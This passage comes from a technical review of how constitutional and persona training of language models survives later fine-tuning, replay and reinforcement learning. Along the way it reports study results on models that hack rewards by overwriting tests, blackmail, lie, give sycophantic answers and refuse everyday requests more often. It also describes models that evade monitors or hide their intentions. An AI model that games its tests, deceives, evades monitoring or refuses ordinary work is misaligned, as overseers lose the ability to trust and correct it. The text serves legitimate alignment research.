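A model can lose its answer format during the document phase, so Jiang and colleagues kept 64 question-answer pairs in it. A few examples are enough to preserve the format because the same convention applies to every question.

Specific facts are harder to keep. In one of the film experiments, the model first learned the answers to the old questions almost perfectly, then trained on the old articles, which contain the same facts. Afterwards, it answered only 30% of those questions correctly. A model trained only on the new articles scored 27.6% on the questions about them, so training on the old articles had removed nearly all the benefit of training on the questions.

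Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's general abilities. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Ordinary fine-tuning made the model better at Verilog but worse at answering unrelated questions about science and general knowledge.

A model's character can change even if the model can still describe it accurately. After a few demonstrations that conflicted with the charter, the dispatcher models that Baines and colleagues trained still recited the charter and stated a preference for its rules, but they mostly picked the cheapest crew. Petrel's developers could miss a similar change if they tested only Petrel's format, facts and arithmetic.

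### Compassion for animals after unrelated training

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested how long a model's compassion for animals lasts during later training. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 3,000 synthetic documents, such as policy memos and news articles, that associate AI assistants with compassion for animals. They trained another copy on a similar number of short chats in which the assistant gives compassionate answers. They then trained both copies on ordinary instruction examples unrelated to animals.

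The test has 26 questions. In one, a farmer asks how to plan spraying 1,200 acres of corn against aphids and doesn't mention animal welfare. A language model judges the reply on several criteria, including whether it identifies the harm to animals and offers ways to reduce it. The scores are the percentage of criteria met.

| Unrelated instruction examples | Trained on documents | Trained on chats |
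|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 40.4 |
| 2,500 | 47.9 | 41.7 |
| 5,000 | 52.2 | 51.7 |

After 5,000 examples, the documents' large advantage had shrunk to half a point, which was not statistically significant. Forgetting explains only part of this, because the document-trained model lost 25 points overall while the chat-trained model gained 11. Both models also improved between 2,500 and 5,000 examples, although nothing in the new data concerned animals.

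Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that the chat-trained model improved because the later examples were structured differently from the compassionate chats. Length could be part of the explanation, since the compassionate replies averaged only 74 tokens and a model that learns to answer briefly has less room to meet several criteria. If so, the original 36-point gap partly reflected the style of the answers.

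The comparison also has no model that went through the same instruction training without any animal data, so it shows that documents lost their advantage over chats but doesn't show that their effect disappeared. In a separate experiment that used documents about urban density as a control, Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that the animal documents made the model more compassionate towards humans, and this difference was still statistically significant after instruction tuning.

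### Blackmail after constitutional midtraining

The most encouraging evidence that character lasts comes from a 2026 study led by Oxford doctoral student Desiree Cho. The University of Oxford's *New research investigates whether introducing constitutional principles earlier can improve AI safety* describes how the team trained models on documents based on Anthropic's constitution. The team tested the models directly after this training, after general chat training, and after benign fine-tuning on school mathematics problems.

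The team started from a base model with 120 billion parameters and mixed the documents evenly with high-quality pretraining text. The control trained only on the pretraining text. At the three points, the models trained on the documents blackmailed 18.5, 18.7 and 17.5 percentage points less often than the control. They also did better on safety questions throughout, including questions unlike those in the documents, and scored no worse on tests of general ability.

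The difference between the models lasted through chat training. Chat training increased blackmail in all of them, so the documents reduced the damage without preventing it. Directly after the documents, the models were also better at resisting two turns of pressure from a user, resolving conflicts between values, and behaving consistently whether or not the prompt included a statement that someone was monitoring them. These gains were gone after chat training.

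Cho's team also tested whether the order of topics within the documents matters. They extracted 40 values from the constitution, measured how similar each was to the others with a text-embedding model, and grouped them into four clusters, from the most central (core ethical values) to the most peripheral (honesty and related values). They trained some models on the clusters in that order and others on all four throughout training. The order had no lasting effect, and neither did adding passages of explicit reasoning to the documents.

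This null result is useful to developers because shuffling documents is simpler than arranging them. The test was limited, though, because the four clusters' average similarity scores ranged only from 0.58 to 0.63, so the "central" values were barely more central than the "peripheral" ones. The experiment also kept all the documents in one stage, so it did not test whether documents should come before demonstrations.

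### Possible reasons for the different results

Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that starting from a chat model may explain why their effect faded when other researchers' effects lasted. Tice and colleagues, for example, trained base models on documents and still found a benefit after both chat training and benign fine-tuning. But when Brazilek and Tidmarsh started from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary instruction tuning also greatly reduced compassion, so the starting checkpoint can't be the whole explanation.

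The amount of text is a more plausible cause. The animal documents totaled 5.1 million tokens, while the constitutional documents totaled 137 million without reasoning passages and 258 million with them. But Cho's model was 15 times larger, so it received only about two to three times as many document tokens per parameter. Neither study varied the amount of text alone.

Replay may also have helped, since Cho's team mixed in pretraining text and Brazilek and Tidmarsh describe no such mixing. The training methods also differed, with Brazilek and Tidmarsh using LoRA for both the documents and the later instruction training. In one of Marek and colleagues' experiments, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more, although some developers expect it to limit forgetting.

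The best evidence indicates that durability depends partly on which behaviour researchers measure. Cho's models kept their advantage on blackmail but lost it under conversational pressure, although the checkpoint, documents, replay and chat training were the same in both tests. Cho's team suggests that documents can durably change a model's default behaviour but help it less in resisting pressure. This fits most of the results, but the blackmail scenario also puts the model under pressure, by threatening to shut it down.

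The later chat data probably matters too. The 120-billion-parameter model in Nutter and colleagues' study lost most of its blackmail advantage during chat training. It may be one of Cho's models, since its blackmail rate also began about 19 points below the control's. Petrel's developers should therefore measure durability with the chat data they plan to use, and include a control trained without the documents.

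### Calculating how much replay to add

The replay ratio $r$ is the share of training tokens that come from earlier data. If $R$ is the number of replay tokens and $D$ the number of new document tokens:

$$r = \frac{R}{R+D} \qquad\text{so}\qquad R = \frac{r}{1-r}\,D$$

Baines and colleagues trained their largest dispatcher model on 190 million tokens of documents and an equal amount of replay, a ratio they describe as standard practice. The table shows how much replay other ratios would require for the same documents.

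| Replay ratio | Replay tokens | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.9 million | 192 million |
| 0.1 | 21 million | 211 million |
| 0.5 | 190 million | 380 million |
| 0.9 | 1.71 billion | 1.9 billion |
| 0.99 | 18.8 billion | 19 billion |

The total grows by a factor of $1/(1-r)$, so replay adds relatively little training until $r$ reaches about one half, after which the total rises quickly. Raising $r$ from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the run five times as long with exactly the same documents.

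These figures count a token every time the model trains on it. The dispatcher model trained on every document four times, so a developer who calculated replay from the unique tokens would add only a quarter of the intended amount.

### When too much replay stops the model from learning

A high replay ratio uses more compute and also dilutes the documents. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* measured the effect of this dilution by training small models from scratch on web text mixed with varying shares of invented biographies. The share of biographies is $1-r$ if the web text counts as replay.

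A 70-million-parameter model trained on 320,000 biographies learned almost nothing when the biographies made up 25% of the mixture or less, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. A 410-million-parameter model trained on 1.28 million biographies recalled almost none of the facts when the biographies made up 30% of the mixture (a replay ratio of 0.7), but about 80% of them when the share was 40% (a replay ratio of 0.6).

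Longer training did not solve the problem. At a 20% share, the 70-million-parameter model still recalled almost none of the biographies after training on each one about 3,000 times.

Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity and uses it where it reduces the total loss most. In a simplified version, suppose that one more unit of capacity would reduce the loss on the documents by $h$ or the loss on general text by $g$. Storing the documents is worthwhile only if:

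$$(1-r)\,h > r\,g$$

If $h$ is twice $g$, the documents are worth storing only when $r$ is below two-thirds. Even slightly above that ratio, additional capacity is better used for general text, however long training lasts. A small change in the mixture can therefore raise recall from almost none of the facts to most of them.

The inequality also suggests that a larger model or a higher $h$ can help when a high ratio is unavoidable. A larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in general text, so $g$ is smaller and the documents can make up a smaller share. Training on fewer facts raises $h$ because each fact appears more often, so a firm with a thousand manuals might do better to train on the most important hundred. Short rewordings also raise $h$, because they state each fact in fewer tokens. The researchers tested both ways of raising $h$ on invented and real biographies,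 and found that models remembered significantly more without losing general ability.

These thresholds should not be applied directly to persona documents, because every biography contains separate, arbitrary facts, while thousands of persona documents repeat the same few traits. Tice and colleagues' documents changed the models' choices even at about 1% of the training data, though they worked better when concentrated in a short final stage. Dilution may therefore weaken a trait without preventing the model from learning it. But if a persona document also contains many specific facts, such as the names of Petrel's developers and products, the model could learn the traits and not the facts.

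### Replaying pretraining text during the document stage

Preserving general language ability may take very little replay. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on 12 kinds of text. They measured forgetting by the rise in the loss on pretraining data, and found that a replay ratio of 0.01 prevented most of it. They fitted this formula for the loss on pretraining data after fine-tuning:

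$$L = L_0 + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\left((1+Br)N\right)^{\alpha}} + E$$

Here $L_0$ is the loss before fine-tuning, $D$ is the number of unique fine-tuning tokens and $N$ is the number of parameters. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each kind of text. In the formula, replay multiplies $N$ by $1+Br$, so a model with replay forgets as little as a larger model without it. For scientific papers, $B$ is 544 and $\alpha$ is 0.74. A replay ratio $r$ of 0.01 therefore has the same effect as making the model 6.4 times larger, which reduces the middle term to about a quarter.

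This does not show that 1% is enough for Petrel, because a model's loss on web text can stay low while its answers or behaviour get worse, and because Bethune and colleagues used at most 30 million unique tokens of new text. But their result does suggest that ratios near one half need a justification beyond preserving general language ability.

One possible reason to use replay is that it can help the model learn the new material. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) trained 150-million-parameter models on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instruction data. When the final stage included a well-chosen amount of general text, the models learned as much as they would have from up to 1.87 times as much new data without replay. Replay helped most when the model had seen none of the new data during pretraining, and it no longer helped when three-quarters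 of that data had appeared earlier in training. Documents about an invented assistant are more like the first case.

Liu and colleagues also found that mixing specialised and general text worked better than specialised text alone, for learning the new subject and for limiting forgetting. In their experiments with code, the share of specialised text could be high when it was added early in training but had to be lower when it was added late. A developer who adds persona documents to a late checkpoint therefore has a reason to use more replay, although too much would dilute the documents.

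Replay can't fully compensate for introducing material late. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (Baek, Maini and colleagues, 2026) compared models that saw a collection of symbolic music throughout pretraining with models that saw it only during fine-tuning. Replay ratios of 0.1 and 0.2 helped the models that saw the music late, but their loss on unseen music was still higher than that of models with early exposure and no replay. Tice and colleagues, however, found that late documents shaped character about as well as early ones. Predicting music may depend on skills that take longer to develop than a tendency to choose the better of two actions.

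Developers often don't have the original pretraining data, since most companies don't release it. Marek and colleagues found that a model can generate a substitute. When they gave Llama 3.2 1B Instruct only the marker that begins a text, it produced passages resembling its pretraining data, such as the opening of a medical paper or some Python code. They replayed these passages while training the model on Verilog.

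They also compared two ways of training on replayed text. Ordinary next-token training makes the word that comes next in the text more probable. The alternative penalises any change from the original model's predictions, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and current models' probabilities. If the next word in a replayed passage is "however" and the original model gave it a probability of 5%, ordinary training raises that probability, while the KL penalty discourages any move away from 5%.

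The KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting, whether the replayed text came from the model itself or from Olmo 3's public pretraining data. Ordinary training on the Olmo text caused more forgetting than using no replay, possibly because the model had to learn another unfamiliar set of text. Developers who replay whatever public text is convenient into a finished chat model this way could therefore make forgetting worse. Baines and colleagues also used Olmo data with Gemma and GLM models, but they started from base models, where the problem may be smaller.

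A low learning rate also reduces forgetting, but it needs many more training steps. With replay, Marek and colleagues could use a high rate and reach the same loss on the new data much sooner. The main exception was a 6-million-parameter model that had almost no spare capacity after pretraining on 17,000 tokens per parameter. It could learn Spanish only by getting worse at English, even with the KL penalty.

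### Replaying ordinary chat during demonstrations

General text does little to preserve skills a model learns in chat training. Google DeepMind found this when it trained Gemini on demonstrations of positive traits. The demonstrations contained no tool calls, so the model sometimes became worse at using tools.

Training on the demonstrations alone, after Gemini's normal chat training, was much more likely to make the model behave strangely than training on them mixed with the normal chat data. The team gives no figures for this comparison and doesn't recommend a ratio. The mixed recipe also started from an earlier checkpoint and trained on everything together, so the benefit may come partly from avoiding a separate final stage.

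Ordinary chat also shows the model when a trait doesn't apply. The team argues that if nearly every example has the form "in situation X, show trait Y", the model can achieve a low loss by showing Y all the time. This may be how Gemini learned to ask for clarification of "What is 1+1?" If Petrel's demonstrations all concern half-remembered facts, ordinary chats with plain, confident answers would help the model distinguish the two cases. The developers should first remove any ordinary replies that present guesses as facts.

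Kotha and Liang measured the effect of replay, though on a skill rather than a trait. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on a limited set of web browsing demonstrations. Replaying general instruction data improved its browsing accuracy by up to 4.5%, so including ordinary chat data doesn't have to reduce what a model learns from demonstrations.

Mixing in ordinary chat may not protect what the model learned only from documents, however. Baines and colleagues' Python 4 demonstrations included 10% ordinary chat, yet the models still used the held-out rules less as training went on. A larger share might have helped, but ordinary chat contains nothing about Python 4, so it gives the model no practice with those rules.

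### Replaying persona documents in later stages

A more direct way to protect the documents' effect would be to include some of them in the demonstration stage. None of the replay studies above did this and then measured character, so it is the least tested of the three options. In the closest experiment, which tested facts rather than character, Jiang and colleagues brought the new film articles back during the question phase. This did not help their model, but forgetting was not its main problem.

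In the dispatcher experiments, the model still knew what the charter said, so replaying descriptions of it might not have changed how the model acted.

Documents with worked examples are more promising, because each one also shows the right decision. For Petrel, these could be stories in which it half-remembers a date and says so, or is certain of a pump's pressure limit and states it plainly. They would be especially useful for traits that the demonstrations don't cover.

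Replaying text that the model generates itself might have a similar effect without requiring developers to store the documents. Marek and colleagues trained a tiny model on four tasks in sequence, such as addition and sorting digits. Before each new task, they had the current model generate examples of the earlier ones. Replaying these examples eliminated the forgetting. A model that has just trained on persona documents might likewise generate some of them without a prompt. Petrel's developers would need to check these passages before using them, since replay would also reinforce any mistakes about Petrel.

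The ratio needs care because documents and chats carry different amounts of loss. In the dispatcher demonstrations, the assistant's replies made up only about 2% of the tokens. If persona documents were 10% of all tokens in that stage, they would account for about 85% of the tokens in the loss:

$$\frac{0.10}{0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.02} \approx 0.85$$

If every token in the loss had equal weight, the stage would mostly be further document training. To make documents 10% of the tokens in the loss, the developers would have to reduce them to about 0.2% of all tokens. Demonstrations with longer replies would allow a larger share of documents.

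A trial would take little compute because the demonstration stage is short. The developers could run the stage once with persona documents, once with the same number of tokens of general text and once with neither, then compare Petrel's behaviour after benign fine-tuning. The general-text run is necessary because any benefit might come from training on prose rather than from the content of the documents. If persona replay helps, they would still need to check whether the effect lasts through reinforcement learning, which can weaken it in other ways.

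## Adding reinforcement learning after documents and demonstrations

Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own responses, is often the last stage of training. In some studies the documents' effect lasts through this stage, while in others it fades or is replaced by the opposite behaviour. This may be because some rewards favoured the behaviour in the documents and others did not.

Suppose a user asks Petrel when a town hall opened, and Petrel's best guess is 1874, with a 30% chance of being right. A judge that compares replies with the persona documents would score "1874, but I may be wrong" highest, so its reward agrees with the documents. A program that checks only the year would give that reply the same score as a plain "1874", so its reward is neutral. A judge that penalizes any sign of doubt would favor the plain "1874", so its reward conflicts with the documents.

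The same reward can be neutral toward the documents for one reply and conflict with them for another. If Petrel is so unsure that it declines to name a year, it scores zero, while a guess scores 0.3 points on average. In this case the reward program conflicts with the documents, although its designers may have thought of it as a simple test of accuracy.

### Rewards that agree with the documents

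Kutasov and colleagues prepared four snapshots of a Haiku-class model, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and then trained each with reinforcement learning in environments aimed at improving harmlessness.

| Snapshot | Constitutional documents | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | General chat and tool use, mostly ordinary tasks such as mathematics and coding |
| 2 | Yes | The same general data |
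| 3 | Yes | High-quality demonstrations of harmlessness |
| 4 | Yes | Answers to questions about the model's values and beliefs |

During the run, the researchers tested the models for harmful actions such as blackmail, asked them about the constitution, and ran a broader automated assessment. The benefits of the documents and the high-quality demonstrations lasted. Harmful behaviour also declined in the snapshot without documents, as expected from harmlessness training.

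The researchers go further and conclude that documents interact positively with reinforcement learning. This would require the document-trained models' lead to grow during the run. A better final model is not enough to show an interaction, because a model that starts and finishes 20 points ahead has gained no more from reinforcement learning than the model it is compared with. The benefits were also uneven, since reinforcement learning improved the models' recall of the constitution but not their answers to open-ended questions about values.

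In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues varied the training environments, most of which contained a harmful request in an ordinary chat. They added tool definitions and more complicated system prompts to some environments and left the users' messages unchanged. Harmful actions in the tests fell slightly faster with these additions, even though the tools were never useful for the task. The effects of a reward that agrees with the earlier training may therefore carry over better if the prompts resemble the settings in which the model will work.

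Khursheed and colleagues also used a reward that matched the earlier stages of their character training. They trained gpt-oss-20b on 25 million tokens of documents about a constitution, then on 5,104 demonstrations, 2,052 of which concerned the constitution. The last stage was 60 steps of reinforcement learning, in which a language model scored each answer for consistency with the constitution. Afterwards, the models almost always chose the cheeses and the American companies that they were supposed to prefer under the constitution.

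The documents and demonstrations had reduced lying on a test of factual questions, but after the constitution-based reward, lying returned almost to its original rate, even though the constitution required honesty. Two of the three character-trained models also took harmful actions in agentic tests somewhat more often than the original gpt-oss-20b. Rewarding a model for following a document as a whole does not necessarily improve every behaviour the document describes.

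In Anthropic's 2025 study *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues wrote two sets of documents, one in which Claude never exploits flaws in how its work is scored (reward hacking) and one in which it always does. Neither set contained demonstrations. They trained a Haiku base model on each set, then applied either supervised chat training or reinforcement learning for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The documents against reward hacking still reduced it after reinforcement learning, but had no effect after supervised training. The researchers suggest this is because supervised examples come from outside the model, while reinforcement learning works with responses the model already tends to give.

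Reinforcement learning that rewards the intended character traits can also teach them without any documents. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's usual reinforcement learning data with difficult conversations designed around 15 traits, such as honesty and openness to correction. Each conversation came with criteria for a good reply. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 tests than a model given the same amount of ordinary training, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher.

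The researchers then trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness. This reward didn't significantly improve results on any of ten representative tests, while the trait-based reward had significantly improved seven. This is unusually direct evidence that the reward matters more than the prompts. The trait-trained model refused everyday requests slightly more often (2.7% against 1.5%).

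### Rewards that are neutral towards the documents

In March 2026, OpenAI tested training on documents followed by reinforcement learning with a neutral reward. Its researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs, or about 340 million tokens. A second copy trained on the same number of documents about badly behaved AIs, and a third skipped this stage. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions.

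The researchers included no safety training, because it could have hidden or amplified the documents' effect. They also mixed no replay data into the document stage, unlike Tice and colleagues in their final-stage runs.

The documents' effect depended on how closely a test resembled them:

- On multiple-choice questions like those behind the documents, the models finished in the expected order, with the good documents first, no documents second and the bad documents last. The differences were smaller than in Tice and colleagues' study.
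- On five of seven chat tests, the two document-trained models scored about the same. Both did at least as well as the model without documents on all seven. The good documents led to less blackmail, but the bad ones led to better behaviour on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing.
- On agentic tests, the average scores of the three models did not differ significantly. The model trained on good documents did best on tests of collusion and falsified logs, and worst on one that involved checking long documents.

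The documents' effect on the multiple-choice results survived reinforcement learning, so the training did not erase their effect altogether. The documents may never have had much influence on tasks that looked very different from them. OpenAI's researchers also suggest that both sets of documents made safety a more prominent topic for the model, which would explain why even stories about bad AIs sometimes helped.

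Tice replied that the results showed the effect of documents can last through heavy reinforcement learning, at least on tests close to their content. The team had made the dataset in about three days to answer a narrow question, and Tice expected further work on it to improve results in agentic settings. But Tice also accepted the results as some evidence that descriptions carry over less easily to agentic tasks. This seems fair, since the study tested only one collection of stories, which neither explained a constitution nor gave demonstrations of it.

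Hu and colleagues used an even simpler neutral reward, which depended only on whether an answer had the right format. After this training, the model trained on documents in favour of reward hacking was still more sycophantic and deceptive than the model trained without documents. It also tried to overwrite the tests for its own code more often, in 0.09% of cases compared with 0.02%. More realistic training for helpfulness and harmlessness later removed nearly all the deception and test overwriting. Unlike the format reward, the reward in this later training discouraged these behaviours.

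Training on tasks unrelated to a trait can still weaken it. As a control, Khursheed and colleagues trained two of their character-trained models on ordinary bug-fixing tasks, with tests that the models could not edit. Before this training, both models almost always preferred American companies. Afterwards, one preferred them 59.5% of the time and the other 77.0%.

### A reward that fits two motives

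The dispatcher experiments are harder to classify. In one of them, Baines and colleagues trained their grafted Gemma 4 26B models with reinforcement learning instead of the ambiguous demonstrations, using the same kind of assignment. The crew that fit the charter was always also the cheapest, so the reward never conflicted with the charter documents.

With supervised demonstrations, the charter documents raised the rate at which the model chose the charter's crew by 34%. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, they raised it by only 8%, and models with and without the documents both came to choose the cheapest crew in a small majority of cases. The same project found a 20-point gap after grafting and demonstrations. It is unclear how that gap relates to the 34%, but 8% is much smaller than either.

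In a version where the model wrote out its reasoning, the documents had a moderate effect, which 256 steps of reinforcement learning reduced slightly. The model often used the charter to narrow down the crews, and sometimes quoted phrases that it had seen only in the documents, but then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Petrel could also quote its principles in its reasoning and still bluff in its answer.

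The way this kind of reinforcement learning works suggests a reason. The model produces a group of responses to one prompt, and training makes each response more or less probable according to how far its reward is above or below the group's average. Suppose a share $p$ of the responses apply the charter and are correct with probability $a$, while the others look for the lowest price and are correct with probability $b$. On average, a response that applies the charter differs from the group's average reward by:

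$$a - \left[pa + (1-p)b\right] = (1-p)(a-b)$$

The charter has several steps, and a model that can't write them down will make mistakes. If it applies the charter correctly 60% of the time, finds the lowest price 90% of the time, and tries each method equally often, the charter responses score 0.15 below average. Reinforcement learning then makes them less probable, even though applying the charter correctly always gives the right answer. Supervised demonstrations don't have this bias because they always contain the right answer.

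Baines and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the smaller loss when the model could reason in writing. It may also explain why their result differs from Hu and colleagues', in which the documents' effects survived reinforcement learning better than supervised training. Unlike the dispatch task, Hu and colleagues' harmlessness reward didn't offer the model an easier route to the same score.

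### Rewards that oppose the documents

Khursheed and colleagues directly tested reinforcement learning whose reward could conflict with the constitution, which prohibited gaming any evaluation. After training two of their models on documents, demonstrations and the constitution-based reward, they trained them further in coding environments that could be exploited. In some, the model could edit the test cases that determined its reward.

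To measure reward hacking, the researchers used separate coding problems with tests that contradict the task, so a solution can pass only by cheating. On one set, the original gpt-oss-20b cheated on 3% of problems before this training and 38% afterwards. The model that followed its rules because its constitution assigned them cheated on 52% after the training, and the model whose rules were based on support for America cheated on 13%. After the ordinary bug-fixing control, the same two models cheated on 0.5% and 6.4%, respectively.

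The gap between 52% and 13% was within the variation the researchers found between repeated runs, so it is weak evidence that a constitution with reasons is safer. They had only two usable runs of the first model and three of the second. Across all five runs, the models cheated on about 29% of problems, so character training may have reduced cheating a little but did not prevent it.

The character-trained models kept some of their character outside the coding tasks. On short written tasks with an obvious way to inflate the score, they still cheated about half as often as gpt-oss-20b after the same coding training. They also mostly kept the cheese preference, although it fell to 46% in one of the two usable runs of the model with assigned rules.

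Character training may also have made cheating harder to detect. On a set of larger software problems, three monitoring models caught a smaller share of the character-trained models' cheating than of gpt-oss-20b's. Most of this gap arose because the models cheated on different problems. On the 70 problems where every model cheated, the monitors caught each model about equally often.

Khursheed and colleagues ran a second experiment that rewarded models for complying with harmful requests phrased in one particular style. Character training slowed the rise in compliance, but by the end the character-trained models complied about as often as gpt-oss-20b. A model whose constitution had no rule against harm took about as long to change, so the rule doesn't explain the delay. The character-trained models' reasoning still referred to their rules, and in 92% of their harmful answers it included an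 argument that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% for gpt-oss-20b.

*Shallow Beliefs* trained a model on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, then rewarded the behaviour during reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. Before reinforcement learning, the model defended the documents' view when questioned directly, in related tasks and in debates.

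After reinforcement learning, models trained with the documents were more misaligned than models trained without them. On a combined misalignment score from 0 to 1, the four runs with documents finished between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without them between 0.25 and 0.36. Some of the difference existed before reinforcement learning, mainly on a blackmail test, but the gap remained significant when that test was excluded. Telling the model in the training prompt that hacking was acceptable worked much better than the documents, and left it about as well behaved as models that had never learned to hack.

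The same researchers then wrote documents with a new claim, that AIs which hack rewards tend to judge actions by their consequences. After the model learned to hack, it cited consequences as an ethical reason significantly more often. Hacking without the documents had no such effect. Documents can therefore influence what a model learns from reinforcement learning, but they seem better at creating a new link than at breaking one that the model learned in pretraining.

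Hu and colleagues found that such an influence can also stay hidden until reinforcement learning, so a test given just before that stage can miss it. After supervised chat training, models rarely reasoned about how to maximise their reward, whichever documents they had trained on. The researchers then used reinforcement learning that rewarded both honest and exploitative solutions. All the models began to hack more, but those trained on documents in favour of hacking reasoned about reward much more often than the others.

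### Mixing the constitution-based reward back in

An obvious remedy for a bad reward is to keep rewarding the model for following the constitution. Khursheed and colleagues added single-turn questions about the constitution to every step of the exploitable coding training, enough that the answers made up about a quarter of the tokens the model produced. The same judge as before scored these answers. As a control, they instead added ordinary chat prompts and rewarded helpfulness.

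With the constitution-based reward, the two models cheated on the coding problems at least as much as they did with ordinary chat. On the short written tasks, they cheated on 26% and 24% of prompts, down from 37% for both with ordinary chat.

Some of the constitution questions covered the relevant topic, not gaming a measure of success. But they were single questions with written answers, while the harmful reward came from long coding sessions with tools. The benefit appeared only in tests that shared the questions' format. The researchers suggest that constitution-based rewards might work better if they were used inside agentic tasks or if there were more of them.

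In the harmful-request experiment, the constitution-based reward covered the prompts where rule-breaking was not rewarded. This slowed the rise in harmful answers but did not stop it. When two rewards apply to clearly different prompts, the model can earn both by behaving well on one kind and badly on the other.

Reinforcement learning may not preserve a trait that is absent from the training prompts, even when the judge has the full constitution. In another control, Khursheed and colleagues replaced the rewarded harmful requests with harmless ones and kept the constitution-based reward. The models' preference for American companies still ended between 19% and 52%, while the cheese preference stayed at 90% or higher. The reason for this difference is unknown.

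### Whether the reward explains the disagreement

The direction of the reward accounts for many of the results, but not all of them.

| Experiment | Character demonstrations before reinforcement learning | Reward in relation to the documents | Documents' effect afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues | In two of the three models with documents | Agrees | Lasted in all the main groups of tests |
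| Hu and colleagues, documents against hacking | None | Agrees | Weaker but still present |
| OpenAI | None | Neutral | Lasted on similar questions, absent on average in agentic tests |
| Baines and colleagues | None | Fits both the documents and a rival motive | Much weaker without written reasoning |
| Khursheed and colleagues | Yes | Opposes | Mostly lost in coding, partly kept elsewhere |
| *Shallow Beliefs* | None | Favours an act the documents approve | More misalignment than without documents |

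The best evidence that the reward matters comes from comparisons within a single study between models that started from the same point. When Jagadeesh and colleagues changed the reward but kept the same conversations, the benefit disappeared. Khursheed and colleagues' models cheated more after training on exploitable coding tasks than on protected ones, although the tasks also differed in other ways.

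The comparison between Anthropic and OpenAI is much weaker evidence because the experiments differed in several ways. Anthropic's reward targeted harmlessness and OpenAI's did not. Anthropic's documents also explained a constitution and the reasons behind it, while OpenAI's were stories about AIs choosing between two actions. Two of Anthropic's snapshots had also been trained on high-quality demonstrations of the character. Any of these differences could explain why only Anthropic found a lasting benefit in agentic tests. Anthropic's model also had an advantage in those tests before reinforcement learning, so there was a benefit that could last.

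Demonstrations can't be the whole explanation, because Khursheed and colleagues' models had them and still learned to cheat. The number of document tokens doesn't explain the results well either. OpenAI used 340 million tokens and found no overall agentic effect, while Hu and colleagues used 92 million, each seen three times, and their documents against hacking had a lasting effect. Khursheed and colleagues used only 25 million, on a small model with low-rank adapters, so the effects of a larger programme might last longer under a bad reward. But *Shallow Beliefs* used far more text and a larger model, also with adapters, and its documents failed after as few as 24 steps of reinforcement learning.

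The results are easier to reconcile when each behaviour is considered separately. Reinforcement learning strongly changes the behaviour it rewards, whatever the documents say about it. If the documents affected other behaviours, that effect can last, but it may drift when training doesn't exercise the trait. Baines and colleagues' result is a reason to also compare the reward with every motive that could earn it, because a reward that never contradicts the documents can still favour a rival motive that is easier to act on. This remains an interpretation, since none of these studies varied the documents and the reward's direction independently in the same model.

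### What to place before, during and after this stage

Documents and demonstrations should come before reinforcement learning. If Petrel never warns that a date may be wrong, a reward for such warnings has nothing to reinforce. The demonstrations should include the kinds of task that reinforcement learning will use, such as coding with tools. Before reinforcement learning starts, the developers should check that the model shows the character in those tasks as well as in conversation.

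They should also audit the rewards in the same way as the demonstrations, by working out how a model with each plausible motive would score. For questions of fact, they can adjust the score for a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $k$, a guess with probability $q$ of being right is worthwhile only when:

$$q - k(1-q) > 0 \qquad\text{or}\qquad q > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

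With no penalty for a wrong answer, any guess is worth making, but with a penalty of 1, Petrel gains from guessing only when it is more than 50% sure. The developers can choose the penalty $k$ to match the documents' guidance on when to guess. Correcting the reward is more dependable than adding documents to counteract it. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking in environments that encourage it.

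Reinforcement learning should include some prompts on which the model is rewarded directly for showing the intended character. Jagadeesh and colleagues used 5% of prompts for this, which is a reasonable starting point, although they tested no other share and had no document stage. These prompts should cover every important trait and use the same formats as the rest of the training, including long tasks with tools. For honesty, they should include coding tasks in which Petrel has to report that its program doesn't work, because chat questions about honesty are a poor substitute.

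If an exploitable environment has to stay in the mixture, the developers could try a training prompt that says the exploit is acceptable there. *Shallow Beliefs* reports that this worked, but notes that another team found no measurable benefit on the models it tested. The developers should save and test checkpoints early, because nearly every document-trained run in that study learned to hack within 10 to 15 steps. They should also check the model's reasoning for arguments that its rules don't apply. Khursheed and colleagues kept the reasoning out of the reward, following earlier work in which penalising suspicious reasoning taught models to hide their intentions.

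Reminding a model of its constitution is a weak remedy for bad behavior learned during reinforcement learning. Khursheed and colleagues tested this on models that had learned from a bad reward to answer harmful requests. They put the constitution and an instruction to consider it in the models' prompts. Harmful answers became less common in all 12 runs, but most of the effect of the bad reward remained. If Petrel has learned to bluff, its developers should return to the last good checkpoint, correct the reward and repeat the run.

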